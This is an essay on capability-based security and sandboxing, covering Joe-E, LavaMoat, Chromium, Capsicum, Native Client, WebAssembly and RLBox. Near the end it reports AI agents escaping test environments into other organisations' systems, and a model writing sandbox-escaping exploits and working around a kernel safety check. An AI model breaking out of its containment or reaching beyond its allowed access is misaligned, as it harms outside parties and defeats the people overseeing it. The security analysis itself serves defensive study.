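In 1988, Norm Hardy described a failure of ambient authority. A compiler on a time-sharing system had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The billing records were in the same directory. Users could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output, and when one user gave it the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrote the billing records.

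The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permission. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy. It was acting partly for the system's owner and partly for the user, and a file name doesn't indicate whose permission should apply. An AI agent with access to its owner's accounts is in a similar position when it reads a stranger's email.

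Programmers can fix this particular case by adding a check on the file name, if they think of it. With capabilities, the user would hand the compiler an open file instead of a name. A user who has no capability for the billing file can't hand one over, so they have no way to attempt the attack, and a reviewer of the compiler doesn't have to look for it.

### What Joe-E removes from Java

Java is not capability-safe, even though it is memory-safe and has private fields, which only an object's own class is supposed to use. Mettler, Wagner and Close (2010), in *Joe-E*, explain why and define a capability-safe subset of Java. Every Joe-E program is an ordinary Java program that runs on the standard runtime. A separate program, the verifier, applies simple rules to the source code one file at a time and reports anything outside the subset.

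Each rule removes a way for code elsewhere in the program to invalidate what a reviewer concluded from the code they read. Joe-E forbids Java's native methods, whose bodies are written in another language such as C. Such code can write anywhere in memory, so one native method anywhere in the program could change any object. Java's reflection library, which lets a program examine and use its own parts by name, includes a switch that turns off the protection of private fields. Joe-E withholds that switch because reviewers would otherwise have to search the whole program for code that uses it.

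Any code in a Java program can reach a static field, Java's version of a global variable, without being handed a reference to it. If a static field contained a reference to a customer database, every class in the program would have access to the database. Joe-E therefore allows a static field only if nobody can ever change its contents, including everything those contents refer to, so a program can keep a fixed table of month names in one.

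Java's standard library is the largest source of ambient authority. Any code can create a `File` object from text such as "/home/anna/diary" and then read or delete that file. Joe-E's designers permitted only the library classes and methods that respect capabilities, which they call taming. They removed the constructor that creates a `File` from text. They also removed `getParentFile`, which returns a file's directory, because code that received one harmless file could call it repeatedly to reach the top of the disk and, from there, everything on it.

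Some of the rules prevent less obvious leaks. In Java, a method that fails can throw an exception, an object that travels back through the chain of callers until one of them catches it. Suppose Alice calls Bob, and Bob passes a secret capability to Chuck. If Chuck throws an exception that contains the capability and Bob doesn't catch it, Alice receives the capability, though nothing in Bob's code shows this. Joe-E therefore requires exceptions to be immutable, so that they can't carry capabilities.

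An attacker can also use up nearly all the memory set aside for method calls and then call an object so that it fails halfway through an update. If the attacker's code could keep running, it could use the object in an inconsistent state. Joe-E therefore doesn't let code catch such errors or use Java's `finally` blocks, which run even after an error. Honest programmers often use `finally` to close files and have to write that code another way, though Mettler and colleagues say this was not a serious problem in their own programs.

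Suppose an image viewer written in Joe-E accepts decoders from strangers. The viewer calls a decoder through one method, which takes bytes and returns a picture. The interface requires the decoder to be immutable, so it can't remember one image while it decodes the next. The decoder also can't reach the disk or the network. A reviewer can therefore leave it unread and still be sure that it won't leak a photograph. The decoder could still return the wrong picture, which would matter for an X-ray. It could also run forever or fill up the memory, because Joe-E doesn't limit computation.

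### Thirty lines that handle money

Mettler and colleagues give the example of an online game with its own money, where players write programs that trade with each other. Players may be cheats, so the code must ensure that no trade creates money. Two classes totalling about thirty lines enforce this rule.

`Currency` is an empty class whose objects serve only as the right to mint, because the constructor that creates a purse with money in it requires a `Currency`. `Purse` has two private fields, a currency and a balance. Anyone who has a purse can create an empty one in the same currency, read the balance, or call `takeFrom` to move an amount into the purse from another.

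Only code inside `Purse` can change a balance, because the field is private and Joe-E has removed the ways around that. A reviewer checking the rule can therefore skip the rest of the game, even if it contains a hundred thousand other lines and some of them are hostile. In ordinary Java, the reviewer would have to search those lines for any use of reflection that changes a balance.

The reviewer still has to consider how someone could cheat inside `Purse`. `takeFrom` runs four checks before it moves anything and rejects the transfer if any of them fails.

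| Test in `takeFrom` | What a cheat could do without it |
|---|---|
| Both purses have the same currency | Invent a currency, mint a million coins and swap them for real ones |
| The amount is not negative | Offer a shop a price of −50, so that the shop pays the cheat 50 |
| The amount is at most the payer's balance | Pay 50 from an empty purse, then throw away the purse with −50 in it |
| The receiver's new balance is not negative | Push the receiver's balance past the largest number, so that it becomes negative |

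A price of −50 adds 50 to the cheat's purse and subtracts 50 from the shop's, so the total stays the same. A reviewer who checked only that transfers conserve money would approve the code even if it lacked the test for negative amounts, and shops would lose money to anyone who could influence a price.

The last test checks for arithmetic overflow. Java stores a balance as a signed 64-bit integer, whose largest possible value is 2^63 − 1. If a sum is larger, Java subtracts 2^64 from it without warning. Two non-negative balances add up to at most 2^64 − 2, so a sum that overflows is stored as a number between −2^63 and −2. The test `amount + balance < 0` therefore catches every overflow, as long as neither number was already negative.

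The second test ensures that for the amount. For the balance, the reviewer has to go back to the constructors, and the minting constructor doesn't check its opening balance. Someone with the `Currency` could create a purse containing −100. The third test prevents this purse from paying anyone. The fourth lets it accept only payments of at least 100, and 100 of that money disappears. So only someone who is already allowed to mint can exploit the missing check, and they can use it to destroy money but not to create it.

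None of the tests forbids a purse from paying itself. This is harmless here because the code subtracts the amount from the payer's balance and then adds it to the receiver's. If a purse with 100 pays itself 60, its balance goes to 40 and back to 100. But if the code first calculated both new balances, 40 and 160, and then stored them in that order, the purse would end up with 160. In September 2020, an attacker used this mistake to take about $8 million from bZx, a lending service on the Ethereum blockchain.

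The correct version and the disastrous one look equally reasonable, so a reviewer who didn't think of self-payment could approve either. Joe-E narrows the suspect code to thirty lines, but it doesn't identify the self-payment case. With so few lines, it is practical to test every odd input or to check the class with a program that proves properties of code.

The rule also depends on some things outside the two classes. If two threads called `takeFrom` at once, both could pass the third test before either had subtracted anything, but Joe-E in its standard form supports only single-threaded programs. A game also has to save its purses to disk, and if it saved the receiver's new balance but not the payer's, a restart would create money. The trusted computing base for this property therefore includes the runtime and whatever saves the objects, along with the verifier.

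`Purse` does not prevent theft, because anyone who has a reference to a purse can empty it. A player who wants to pay 20 should create an empty purse, move 20 into it and hand that one over. If the player hands over the main purse instead, they may lose everything even though `Purse` works as intended. A reviewer has to read the trading code to find that mistake.

### A server written for reviewers

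Mettler and colleagues tested Joe-E on Waterken, a web server that uses one Java process to run applications from people who don't trust each other. The server has about 13,000 lines of Joe-E and 4,000 lines of ordinary Java. The ordinary Java can break any of Joe-E's guarantees, so reviewers still have to read nearly a quarter of the server as carefully as they would have to read all of it without Joe-E.

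Waterken handles saving by treating each request as a transaction, after which it stores either all the changed objects or none of them. This requires finding every change, and Waterken would miss one if an application kept a reference to a stored object and altered it between transactions. In ordinary Java, somebody would have to read every application to rule this out. Waterken instead requires the code that runs in a transaction, and whatever it returns, to be of an immutable type, which can't keep a reference to anything changeable. The verifier checks each application for this, so no reviewer has to.

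The same restrictions make caching safe. Joe-E code has no hidden source of variation such as the clock, so the same inputs always give the same page. Waterken can compute a fingerprint of the inputs and reuse an old page whenever the fingerprint matches. In an ordinary Java server, programmers have to work out for each kind of page whether reuse is safe, and they sometimes give up and turn caching off.

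These are good demonstrations, but the people who designed the language also wrote and reviewed the server. The evidence supports the claim that one can build a real server this way and that reviewers can answer certain questions by reading only part of the code. The designers did not time reviewers or count the flaws that reviewers found with and without Joe-E, so the number of hours saved is still a guess.

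Mettler later named this goal in his dissertation, *Language and Framework Support for Reviewably-Secure Software Systems*, which calls a system reviewably secure if an experienced programmer with access to the source code can easily verify its security. A system without flaws can still fail this standard if such a programmer can't easily verify that it is secure. The standard is sensible when the alternative is to keep looking for smarter reviewers. Krishnamurthy, Mettler and Wagner extended this idea in *Fine-Grained Privilege Separation for Web Applications* with a framework that divides a web application into isolated components and gives each one only limited, explicit access.

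### The list that has to be right

The weak point is the tamed library. Somebody has to decide whether each of thousands of Java methods respects capabilities, and one wrong decision can undo the guarantee for every program.

In a 2002 review sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency, David Wagner and Dean Tribble examined E, CapDesk and a web browser called the DarpaBrowser. The browser's design treated the renderer, which draws the web page, as possibly hostile and gave it only the few capabilities it needed. Reviewers therefore don't have to search the renderer, a large and complicated program in any browser, for malicious code. They still have to check the library, because E used Java's library with its own list of permitted methods. Mettler and colleagues report that Wagner and Tribble found a number of methods on this list that gave callers more power than they should have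 had. A hostile renderer could use such a method without needing a flaw in the browser itself.

Joe-E's designers, Wagner among them, left out any Java library method they were unsure about. They still call this selection process, known as taming, a substantial weakness of their approach, and Java's file library justifies their concern. It has a constructor that programs need for opening a named file inside a given directory, but if no directory is given, it will open any file on the disk. Joe-E replaced the constructor with a wrapper that requires a directory. Joe-E's file code also had to reject the name "..", which on most systems means the parent directory.

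According to the Joe-E project's page, that check could be bypassed with a null byte, which is a byte with the value zero. Java allows null bytes inside text, but the underlying C routines treat one as the end of the text. A name made of two dots, a null byte and the letter x is not equal to "..", so it passed the check, but the C routines read only the two dots. A Joe-E program that had received one directory could therefore reach files outside it.

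This is a classic attacker's trick, and noticing it took the kind of imagination that Joe-E is supposed to make less necessary. But the mistake was in one small library, and version 2.2.3 corrected it for every Joe-E program. If each application had contained its own check on file names, someone would have had to find the same mistake in each application.

### Java's own attempt

Java had a different protection, the Security Manager. Before a sensitive operation such as opening a file, the library called the manager to check whether the operation was allowed. The manager checked the chain of method calls that led to the request and where each method's code came from. It normally blocked the operation if any method in the chain lacked the required permission. Trusted library code could mark part of its code as privileged, and the manager then ignored the callers further up the chain.

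Under this scheme, any code could request any file. Whether the request succeeded depended on a policy file, usually separate from the program, and on which methods were in the call chain. The scheme was secure only if hostile code could safely call every privileged section of the library, so each section was a possible confused deputy. In 2012 criminals exploited a flaw of this kind, CVE-2012-4681. A program on a web page used trusted library code to access a restricted class, which it then used to turn off the Security Manager.

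Java's maintainers marked the Security Manager for removal in 2021 and permanently disabled it in Java 24, released in March 2025. They said that hardly anyone used it and that it took a lot of work to maintain. This counts only partly in favour of capabilities, because the Security Manager existed mostly for programs embedded in web pages, which had already died out for other reasons. It also had one advantage, which Mettler and colleagues acknowledge: it could restrict old code that nobody was going to rewrite, whereas Joe-E is meant for new code.

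### Capabilities for JavaScript packages

JavaScript has become the main place where programmers use the object-capability model, because web pages so often mix code from different sources. Google's Caja let a website include a stranger's program in its own page by translating ordinary JavaScript into a capability-safe subset that Caja defined. Ihab Awad, who worked on the project, writes in *Google Caja* that he came to the idea while trying to work out what should happen to access lists when a user shares something that contains other people's things. In the object-capability model, having a reference is itself the permission, so there are no lists to update.

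Google archived Caja in 2021, when it had known vulnerabilities and too few people to keep up with research on web security. Caja's users had to trust a large translator because JavaScript is so irregular, and browsers kept adding features that the translator had to restrict.

Hardened JavaScript, which grew partly out of the same work, needs much less translation because JavaScript has improved. A program first makes all the language's built-in objects unchangeable. Without this step, any package could replace the function that every other package uses to sort a list. The program then runs untrusted code in compartments, each with its own global variables. A compartment starts without network or file access, and the program adds what the code needs.

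LavaMoat applies this to npm, the public registry where JavaScript programmers get most of their packages. The developers of MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet, built it because one bad package could steal their users' money. LavaMoat puts each package in its own compartment and reads a policy file that lists the global functions and other packages each package may use. It can draft the policy by scanning the packages, and people then read and edit the draft.

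In September 2025, an attacker tricked a maintainer into giving up his npm login and published malicious versions of 18 packages, which together had more than two billion downloads a week. One was chalk, which colours text in a terminal. The added code looked for the browser's network functions and any cryptocurrency wallet, and replaced payment addresses with the attacker's own. Under LavaMoat, chalk would have no access to those functions unless the policy listed them, and it doesn't need them to colour text. This follows from LavaMoat's design, but nobody has tested it by exposing a large group of protected and unprotected applications to the same attack.

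A careless developer could still let the attack through. If the developer installs the new version of chalk and regenerates the LavaMoat policy, the scan will find the new code and may add the network functions it uses to the policy. A reviewer would then have to read the policy change and notice one added line. That is far easier than noticing the malicious code, which the attacker had scrambled to make it hard to read.

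Other attacks avoided the running application. When a programmer installs a package, npm lets the package run a script with all the programmer's permissions. Also in September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud used such scripts to search programmers' computers for passwords and access tokens. It used the tokens to publish infected versions of the victims' own packages, and it reached more than 500 packages. In March 2026, attackers hijacked an axios maintainer's account. They published versions of axios, a very popular package for web requests, that brought in another package, whose install script put a remote-control program on the programmer's computer.

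These scripts ran before the application started, so no rule about references inside the application could have stopped them. LavaMoat includes a separate tool that blocks install scripts except for packages the developer has listed. Most packages don't need install scripts, so the list is short. But LavaMoat's developers had to recognise that attackers could use installation before they could block it.

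### Why so few programmers use it

Capability-safe languages have existed for decades, but most programmers have never used one. In *A Practical UNIX Capability System*, Langley (2005) found the existing capability systems excellent but thought their barrier to entry was too high. He was writing about operating systems, where capabilities have since made more progress, for instance in FreeBSD's Capsicum. His complaint still applies to languages. *Awesome Object Capabilities and Capability-based Security* lists Pony and Newspeak, which few companies use. Koppmann (2021) redesigned web applications around capabilities with promising results, but concluded that browsers would need extensions to make them more secure.

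Programmers choose Java largely for its enormous collection of libraries, and Joe-E makes most of them unavailable until someone has tamed or rewritten them. Mettler's group converted an existing HTML parser of more than 10,000 lines, so this is possible for code that mostly computes. Ordinary Java programs can also call Joe-E modules, which lets a company convert one risky component at a time, but reviewers still have to read the unconverted Java as carefully as before.

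Another objection is that programmers will hand out capabilities too freely. Someone tired of passing individual files can pass the whole disk to every object, which restores ambient authority. No verifier will reject the program, because it obeys all the rules. The excess is at least visible in Joe-E, where the first line of a method lists the types of everything the method receives, so a date function that takes a directory stands out. Library designers can also make it convenient to share less. Mettler and colleagues describe a queue that provides a second object which can only add items, so a programmer can easily share just that ability. Melicher's *Controlling Module Authority Using Programming Language Design* (2020) builds more of this control into the language, where modules need capabilities to use resources and declarations describe how they use them.

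A capability can also be taken back after it is given away, though critics long believed it could not. Miller and Shapiro argue in *Paradigm Regained* that the supposed proofs of the critics' view looked only at who had which references and ignored what the objects in between do. Suppose Alice wants to lend Bob a file for an hour. She gives him a forwarding object that passes his requests to the file, and keeps a switch that stops the forwarder. Bob never has a reference to the file itself, so his access ends when Alice uses the switch. A reviewer has to read the forwarder, which is a few lines long. Programmers reuse such patterns widely, so a mistake in one would spread. Murray complained in *Analysing Object-Capability Security* that researchers had done too little formal analysis of them.

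The remaining difficulty is skill. Mettler and colleagues say that programmers will probably need training in capability design, and suggest that one expert could divide a system into modules and decide what each receives. Less specialised programmers could then write the modules, and the verifier would check them. LavaMoat works similarly. Developers of npm packages don't have to know that it exists, and a few people at the company that uses the packages maintain the policy. Those people also have to patch or replace the packages that break because they try to change built-in objects.

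## Does a sandbox make it unnecessary to read the code inside it?

Joe-E and LavaMoat each work on only one language. But some of the riskiest code on a computer is old C that nobody is going to rewrite, or machine code from a stranger. A sandbox can hold both kinds, and it limits what the code inside can reach, whatever that code does. If the sandbox works, a reviewer who wants to protect the user's files doesn't have to read the code inside, even if it is full of memory errors or a criminal wrote it.

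The reviewer reads the sandbox's boundary instead of the code inside it. The boundary consists of the mechanism that confines the code and the interface through which the code makes requests and returns results. Some sandboxes rely on the operating system for the mechanism, while others build it into the enclosed program's own instructions.

### A browser in two processes

An operating system runs each program as one or more processes, each with its own memory. To do anything outside that memory, such as opening a file, a process has to make a system call, which is a request to the operating system's kernel. If the kernel refuses most of a process's system calls, the process can do little except compute.

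Google built its Chrome browser around this idea. *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser* (Barth, Jackson and Reis, 2008) describes the design of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. Older browsers ran as a single process with all the user's powers, so one flaw in an image decoder could give an attacker access to the user's files. Chromium puts the code that parses pages, decodes images and runs JavaScript into a sandboxed process called the rendering engine. A second part, the browser kernel, handles files, passwords and the network. The rendering engine takes in a web page and returns a picture of it. On Windows, it gives up nearly all its access rights before it touches the page.

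The interface between the browser kernel and the renderer is deliberately narrow. When a user wants to upload a photograph, the browser kernel displays the list of files, and by choosing one the user permits the renderer to upload only that file. Barth and colleagues compare this with the DarpaBrowser, the capability-based browser that Wagner and Tribble reviewed.

"The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser" tests the design against 129 vulnerabilities that the makers of Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari had patched in one year, working out where each would have been in Chromium. Of these, 54 let an attacker run their own code. Of those 54, 38 (70%) would have been in the renderer, where the sandbox would have kept the attacker away from the user's files. Another 11 would have been in the browser kernel, which runs outside the sandbox, and the remaining five did not fit either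 part. Eight of the 11 came from passing unchecked inputs to system calls. More sandboxing would not have stopped those eight, because some part of the browser has to make the calls.

This was a thought experiment by Chromium's designers, and it assumes that attackers would not have changed their targets. Attackers could have searched harder for bugs in the browser kernel, which had about 700,000 lines of code. The renderer had about a million. A reviewer concerned only with the user's files could therefore skip the renderer, nearly 60% of the code, but the remaining trusted computing base would still be very large.

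The designers got a better test of the sandbox after building it, when they discovered that their XML parser let a web page retrieve the contents of any address, including files on the user's disk. The renderer passed these requests on unchecked, but the browser kernel blocked the ones for local files because it never grants them to an ordinary web page. This rule stopped an attack the designers had not anticipated. The kernel still fetched pages from other websites, because legitimate pages often load images from other sites.

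Chromium's first design didn't try to protect one website from another. An attacker who took over the renderer could read every site's cookies, which were often enough to get into the user's email. Google later added Site Isolation, which puts different sites in different processes.

### Giving up power before reading the data

Restricting a process took a lot of work in 2010, because operating systems had no tools designed for it. Watson, Anderson and colleagues (2010) found in *Capsicum* that Chromium's sandbox needed hundreds of lines of code or policy on some systems and 22,000 lines of C++ on one. With Capsicum, their addition to the FreeBSD operating system, the sandbox needed about 100 lines.

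A program that uses Capsicum enters capability mode with one system call, and neither that process nor any process it starts can leave. In this mode the program can't use names that apply to the whole machine, such as file paths, process numbers and network addresses, so it loses its ambient authority. It can still use the files and connections it already has open. Unix programs refer to these through file descriptors, which a process can't forge. Capsicum wraps a descriptor in a capability that lists which of about 60 operations are permitted. A program can make a weaker copy of a capability but not a stronger one.

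Some programs need few changes to run in a sandbox. The network tool tcpdump displays passing traffic, so it must parse whatever strangers send, and it has a long history of vulnerabilities. Watson and colleagues changed about ten lines so that it opens everything it needs and enters capability mode before it starts to parse. A malicious packet may still take over the parser, but the attacker can then use only what tcpdump had already opened.

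A capability for a directory lets a program open the files inside it. Capsicum refuses every path that contains "..". A looser rule that forbids ".." only at the top of the permitted directory would work for one sandbox, but two cooperating sandboxes could escape by rearranging the directories during a lookup. The designers chose the stricter rule, which rejects some harmless paths, much as a sound checker rejects some good programs.

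They also had to find every way to reach a file by name, and some were well hidden. One system call runs a program from an already open file, but it still involves a path, because the program file contains the path of a helper program that the kernel also opens. Capsicum covers this case because its check is in the one kernel function that looks up all paths.

Somebody still has to decide where the sandbox boundaries go. In *Towards a Theory of Application Compartmentalisation*, Watson, Murdoch and colleagues describe a program that downloads files. Its code for secure connections has had many flaws, so they put that code in a sandbox. But a malicious server that takes over the sandbox could tamper with later downloads from other servers, which is a reason to use one sandbox per site. Each further division takes programmers' attention and slows the program down. Designers choose boundaries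 partly based on where flaws have appeared before, so they still make some guesses about attacks.

### Two instructions before every write

In the early 1990s, a call from one process to another often took hundreds of times as long as an ordinary function call. In *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (1993), Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues avoided this delay by putting untrusted code in the same process as the program that uses it. They rewrote the untrusted code's machine instructions so that it could not write or jump outside its own region of memory.

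Suppose addresses are 32 bits long (eight hexadecimal digits) and the enclosed code may write only to addresses that begin with 5A. Before each write whose address isn't known in advance, the rewriting tool inserts two instructions. The first clears the high 8 bits of the address, and the second sets them to 5A.

| Step | Address |
|---|---|
| The code tries to write here | 0xDEADBEEF |
| Keep the low 24 bits | 0x00ADBEEF |
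| Set the high 8 bits to 0x5A | 0x5AADBEEF |

The two instructions change the bad address so that the write lands inside the enclosure, and the enclosed code damages only its own 16 megabytes. They don't detect the bad address or stop the program. An address that already begins with 5A comes out unchanged, so correct code behaves as before.

A hostile program might jump past the two inserted instructions, straight to the write. To prevent this, the tool reserves a register, one of the processor's few internal storage slots, for masked addresses. Every such write takes its address from that register, and only inserted code may change the register. If the program jumps straight to the write, the register still contains the last masked address, which is inside the enclosure. The tool masks jump addresses the same way but with a different prefix, so the program can't overwrite its own instructions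 and remove the masks.

Masking only writes and jumps added an average of 4% to the running time of a set of standard test programs. This keeps enclosed code from damaging the rest of the process's memory, but the code can still read that memory, including any passwords there. Masking reads as well prevents this but takes more time, so a reviewer has to know which version is in use.

### Native Client checks code from any compiler

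Something has to check that the masks are there. Wahbe and colleagues noted that a simple program could do this, and Google relied on such a checker in a system that let web pages run machine code at nearly full speed. *Native Client* (Yee, Sehr and colleagues, 2009) explains how the system's narrow checker, called a validator, accepts or rejects a program with no other information about it.

The processors in most PCs made this difficult, because their instructions vary in length and the same bytes can mean different things depending on where the processor starts reading. The bytes B8 CD 80 00 00 put a number in a register. If a program jumps to the second byte, the processor reads CD 80, which is a system call on Linux. A checker that read only from the first byte would not detect the system call.

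Native Client's rules make such jumps impossible. No instruction may cross a 32-byte boundary. If a program calculates where to jump, it must first clear the lowest five bits of the target, which rounds the address down to a multiple of 32. For example, 0x10037 becomes 0x10020. The rules also forbid system calls and any instruction that would change the memory limits set in the processor's segment registers. These limits confine reads as well as writes, so the program doesn't need to mask data addresses.

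The validator starts at the first instruction and moves forward by each instruction's length, making a list as it goes. Yee and colleagues prove that an accepted program can never run an instruction that isn't on this list. There are only three ways to get from one instruction to the next:

- The processor continues with the following instruction, which is on the list because the validator stepped to it in the same way.
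- The program jumps to a fixed address, and the validator has checked that this address is on the list.
- The program jumps to a calculated address, which is a multiple of 32. No instruction crosses such a boundary, so one starts exactly there and is on the list.

Every instruction on the list has passed the check for forbidden ones. It makes no difference who wrote the program or which compiler produced it, so the compiler isn't part of the trusted computing base. Programs ran less than 5% slower on average and 13% slower in the worst case, although some grew in size by more than half.

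The validator had fewer than 600 statements of C, which a person can read in a day. It compiled to about 6,000 bytes of machine code and checked about 30 megabytes of code per second. The proof covers only the method, so the C code still has to implement it correctly. For example, it must get the length of every instruction right, and the developers' early tests with randomly altered programs exposed critical mistakes.

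In 2009 Google invited the public to break Native Client. Google's *Native Client Security Contest* (2009) reports that more than 600 people took part. The winners, Mark Dowd and Ben Hawkes, submitted 12 valid issues, some of them in the validator, and Google's *Security Contest Archive* lists 20 issues from the five winning teams. Google itself concluded that nothing pointed to a fundamental flaw in the design, though most of the jurors who reviewed the entries were outside academics. One juror, Greg Morrisett, whose earlier research Native Client built on, told The Register (2011) that holes in the validator remained a particular worry but that the system was by then "pretty robust".

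Even a checker that one person can read in a day had exploitable flaws, and experts found them within months. But as with Joe-E's library, each fix covered every program at once.

### WebAssembly

Google eventually dropped Native Client in favour of WebAssembly, a portable code format that all major browsers run. A WebAssembly program has its own block of memory, with addresses starting at zero. As Narayan, Garfinkel and colleagues explain in *Segue & ColorGuard*, the runtime adds the block's starting address to every address the program uses. It also leaves a large unused region around the block, and any access to that region stops the program. WebAssembly has no system call instruction, so a program can call only the outside functions its host supplies.

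A sandbox protects the host from the code inside it. Compiling a C program to WebAssembly doesn't remove its buffer overflows, and an attacker can still use them to corrupt the program's own data.

WebAssembly also puts more code into the trusted computing base. Native Client's validator checked the final machine code, whereas browsers check the WebAssembly and then translate it with a compiler whose output they normally trust. In 2023 the developers of Wasmtime, a widely used runtime, disclosed that its compiler sometimes calculated addresses with too many bits, which let a sandboxed program reach memory far outside its own block.

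### Firefox and the data that comes back

A renderer sandbox doesn't protect the page inside it. Suppose Alice follows a link in an email to a page that contains a malicious audio track. If the track takes over the audio decoder, it takes over the whole renderer, and possibly Alice's mailbox too. Narayan, Disselkoen and colleagues use this example in *Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer* (2020) to argue for putting each such library in its own sandbox. Decoders suit this well because they need almost no privileges. A compromised image decoder in its own sandbox can at worst display the wrong image or leak other images of the same type from the same site. Sandboxing the JavaScript engine this way would achieve little, because an attacker who controls it already controls the page.

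Confining the library to a sandbox was easier than protecting the browser from the data it returned. Firefox's programmers had assumed its libraries were safe, so the browser used whatever they returned. While decoding a JPEG, for example, the library can tell the browser how many bytes of input to skip. A library under an attacker's control could give a huge number, and the browser would move its pointer past the end of its buffer. Narayan and colleagues made many such mistakes when they converted the code by hand, and found many of them only after building a tool called RLBox.

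RLBox uses the C++ compiler to find the missing checks. Every value that comes from the library has a special type, "tainted", which means untrusted. The browser can do arithmetic with a tainted number, but the result is also tainted. If browser code uses it as a position in an array or in an `if` test, the program doesn't compile. To get an ordinary number, the programmer has to supply a short function that checks the value, called a validator:

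```
auto w = sandbox.invoke_sandbox_function(get_width, image);
int width = w.copy_and_verify([](int v) {
  return (v > 0 && v <= 4096) ? v : 0;
});
```

The first line calls the library and receives a tainted width. The rest copies the number and replaces it with 0 unless it is between 1 and 4,096. The copy matters because the browser and the library share some memory. If the browser checked the shared value and then read it again, a hostile library could change it between the two reads.

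A reviewer can now skip the decoder and read the validators instead, since RLBox's protection depends on their being correct. Whether a validator is correct depends on what the browser does next. If the browser has set aside space for rows of 2,000 pixels, a validator that accepts rows of up to 4,096 creates a vulnerability. The compiler ensures that the programmer writes some check, but a person still has to work out whether it is the right one.

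In tests with six image, video, audio and compression libraries, pages took 3% longer to load with software fault isolation and 13% longer with separate processes. Memory use rose by 25% with fault isolation and 18% with separate processes, but only while content was loading. Labour is harder to measure. Programmers have to change each call to the library and write the validators. Shravan Narayan, who led the project, says in UC San Diego's *This Framework Will Improve the Security of All Firefox Users* that this can be done "without huge engineering or performance costs". For its first library, the font engine Graphite, Mozilla judged that a rewrite would be a poor use of its engineers.

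Mozilla's *WebAssembly and Back Again* (2021) announced the version for all platforms, which sandboxed five libraries: Graphite, the spelling checker Hunspell, the XML parser Expat, the audio container library Ogg and the font decompressor Woff2. Mozilla expected even an unknown flaw in one of them to be harmless, "assuming we did it right". By August 2026, Mozilla's *RLBox sandboxing* listed one more, the audio library SoundTouch. Firefox uses dozens of outside libraries, and the JPEG and PNG decoders from the original experiment are not on the list. The slow growth suggests that each library takes more work than the researchers' optimism implies, or that sandboxing the busiest libraries still slows the browser too much.

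### Chromium's Rule of 2

Chromium's developers use a simple rule to decide which code needs a sandbox. They call it the Rule of 2. It lists three properties that a piece of code might have:

- It processes input from an untrustworthy source.
- Its language is not memory-safe, which in practice means C or C++.
- It runs with high privilege, outside a sandbox.

Code may have any two of these but not all three. A new image decoder in C++ has the first two, so it must run in a sandbox. A decoder written in Rust may run in the browser's privileged process. C++ code may also run there if it handles only trustworthy input, such as a settings file that came with the browser.

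A reviewer can apply this rule to a design document before anyone writes the code, without having to imagine an attack on the decoder. Deciding whether input is trustworthy still takes some judgement, because data often passes through several parties. The rule targets memory errors, but the eight browser-kernel flaws that Barth and colleagues traced to unchecked system-call inputs could occur just as easily in Rust.

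### How the boundary fails

The sandboxing mechanism can contain a mistake, as Native Client's validator and Wasmtime's compiler did. A process sandbox also relies on the operating system's kernel, and if the enclosed code can exploit a flaw in a system call the sandbox still allows, it can bypass the restrictions. Yee and colleagues expected such flaws, so they gave Native Client an outer sandbox in case the inner one failed, and used the inner one to keep enclosed code away from the kernel.

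An interface can also allow too much while working as designed. Chromium's renderer was allowed to fetch any web address, so an attacker who controlled it could read pages on a company's internal network. Barth and colleagues knowingly accepted this risk because a stricter rule would have broken many ordinary websites. Any component that acts on a sandbox's requests can become a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its own authority, so a reviewer has to consider what an attacker could do with each request.

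Hardware can leak data even when the software boundary is correct. The best-known example is Spectre, which researchers disclosed in January 2018. To save time, a processor predicts the outcome of a test and starts on the following instructions before the test finishes. The earlier line reads `a[i]` only if `i` is between 0 and 9. If the processor has handled many valid positions, it may predict that the next one is valid too and read `a[5000]`. When the test fails, the processor discards the value it read. But the read has already changed which data is in the processor's fast memory, and a program that times its own later reads can work out the value.

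The range checker from the first section would correctly accept this program under its own rule, because the rule covers what a program does and the leak comes from work the processor discarded. Masking addresses helps by leaving the processor no test to guess about, but Narayan and colleagues consider it insufficient because an attacker might get the browser's own code to make the wrong guesses. They left a sandbox that resists Spectre to future work. Browser makers responded partly by moving different sites into separate processes, so that each process holds less worth stealing, and partly by making the clocks available to web pages less precise.

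Finally, people set sandboxes up wrongly or leave them off. Chromium's first sandbox relied on Windows to check access rights, but the FAT32 format used on many USB sticks doesn't store them, so a hijacked renderer could read and write the whole stick. Plug-ins such as Flash ran outside the sandbox by default. Firefox compiled without the RLBox option runs the same libraries without a sandbox, and a user would see no difference. In 2026, OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and a July disclosure by Anthropic about its own evaluations both reported that AI agents had got from test environments into other organisations' systems.

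### Friction and hard barriers

Exploiting a sandboxed program usually takes several flaws, one to take over the code inside and others to escape the sandbox. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic's Mythos Preview wrote a browser exploit that combined four vulnerabilities and escaped both the renderer's sandbox and the operating system's. The model's Firefox exploits didn't have to escape a sandbox. In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues published only cryptographic hashes of the browser exploits, so outsiders couldn't tell which parts of the sandboxes had failed.

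They distinguish friction, which makes an attack slow and tedious, from hard barriers, which rule out a step no matter how long the attacker works on it. They expect friction to lose much of its value because a model can get through tedious work quickly. In one of their Linux exploits, a safety check prevented the model from copying most kinds of kernel data, so it found and used the kinds that the check allowed. The complete exploit took less than a day and cost under $2,000.

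By this standard, adding more sandboxes is partly friction. Suppose an attacker has to break four layers and each takes a skilled person three months. The whole attack takes a year, and few attackers can spend that long. If a model needs one day per layer, the attack takes four days. Four layers still take four times as much work as one, but that is no longer enough to discourage anyone. The less precise browser clocks are friction too, since an attacker can make up for them by measuring more often.

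Masking an address is different, because a write with 5A in the top eight bits of its address lands in the enclosure however long the attacker keeps trying. To escape, the attacker has to find a mistake in the interface or in the code that inserts or checks the masks. So a sandbox comes closest to a hard barrier when very little code has to be correct. Native Client's validator was that small, but a process sandbox on Linux depends on the whole kernel. Blocking most system calls puts many of the kernel's flaws out of reach, but somebody still has to read the kernel code that handles the remaining calls, unless the kernel's developers have proved it correct, as seL4's did.

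## Can code carry a proof that replaces the review?

A sandbox lets a computer run code that nobody has read, but each masked address or call to another process takes extra time. Masking also confines a program only to a region of memory, and can't enforce a finer rule such as "change this record only if its first word is not zero".

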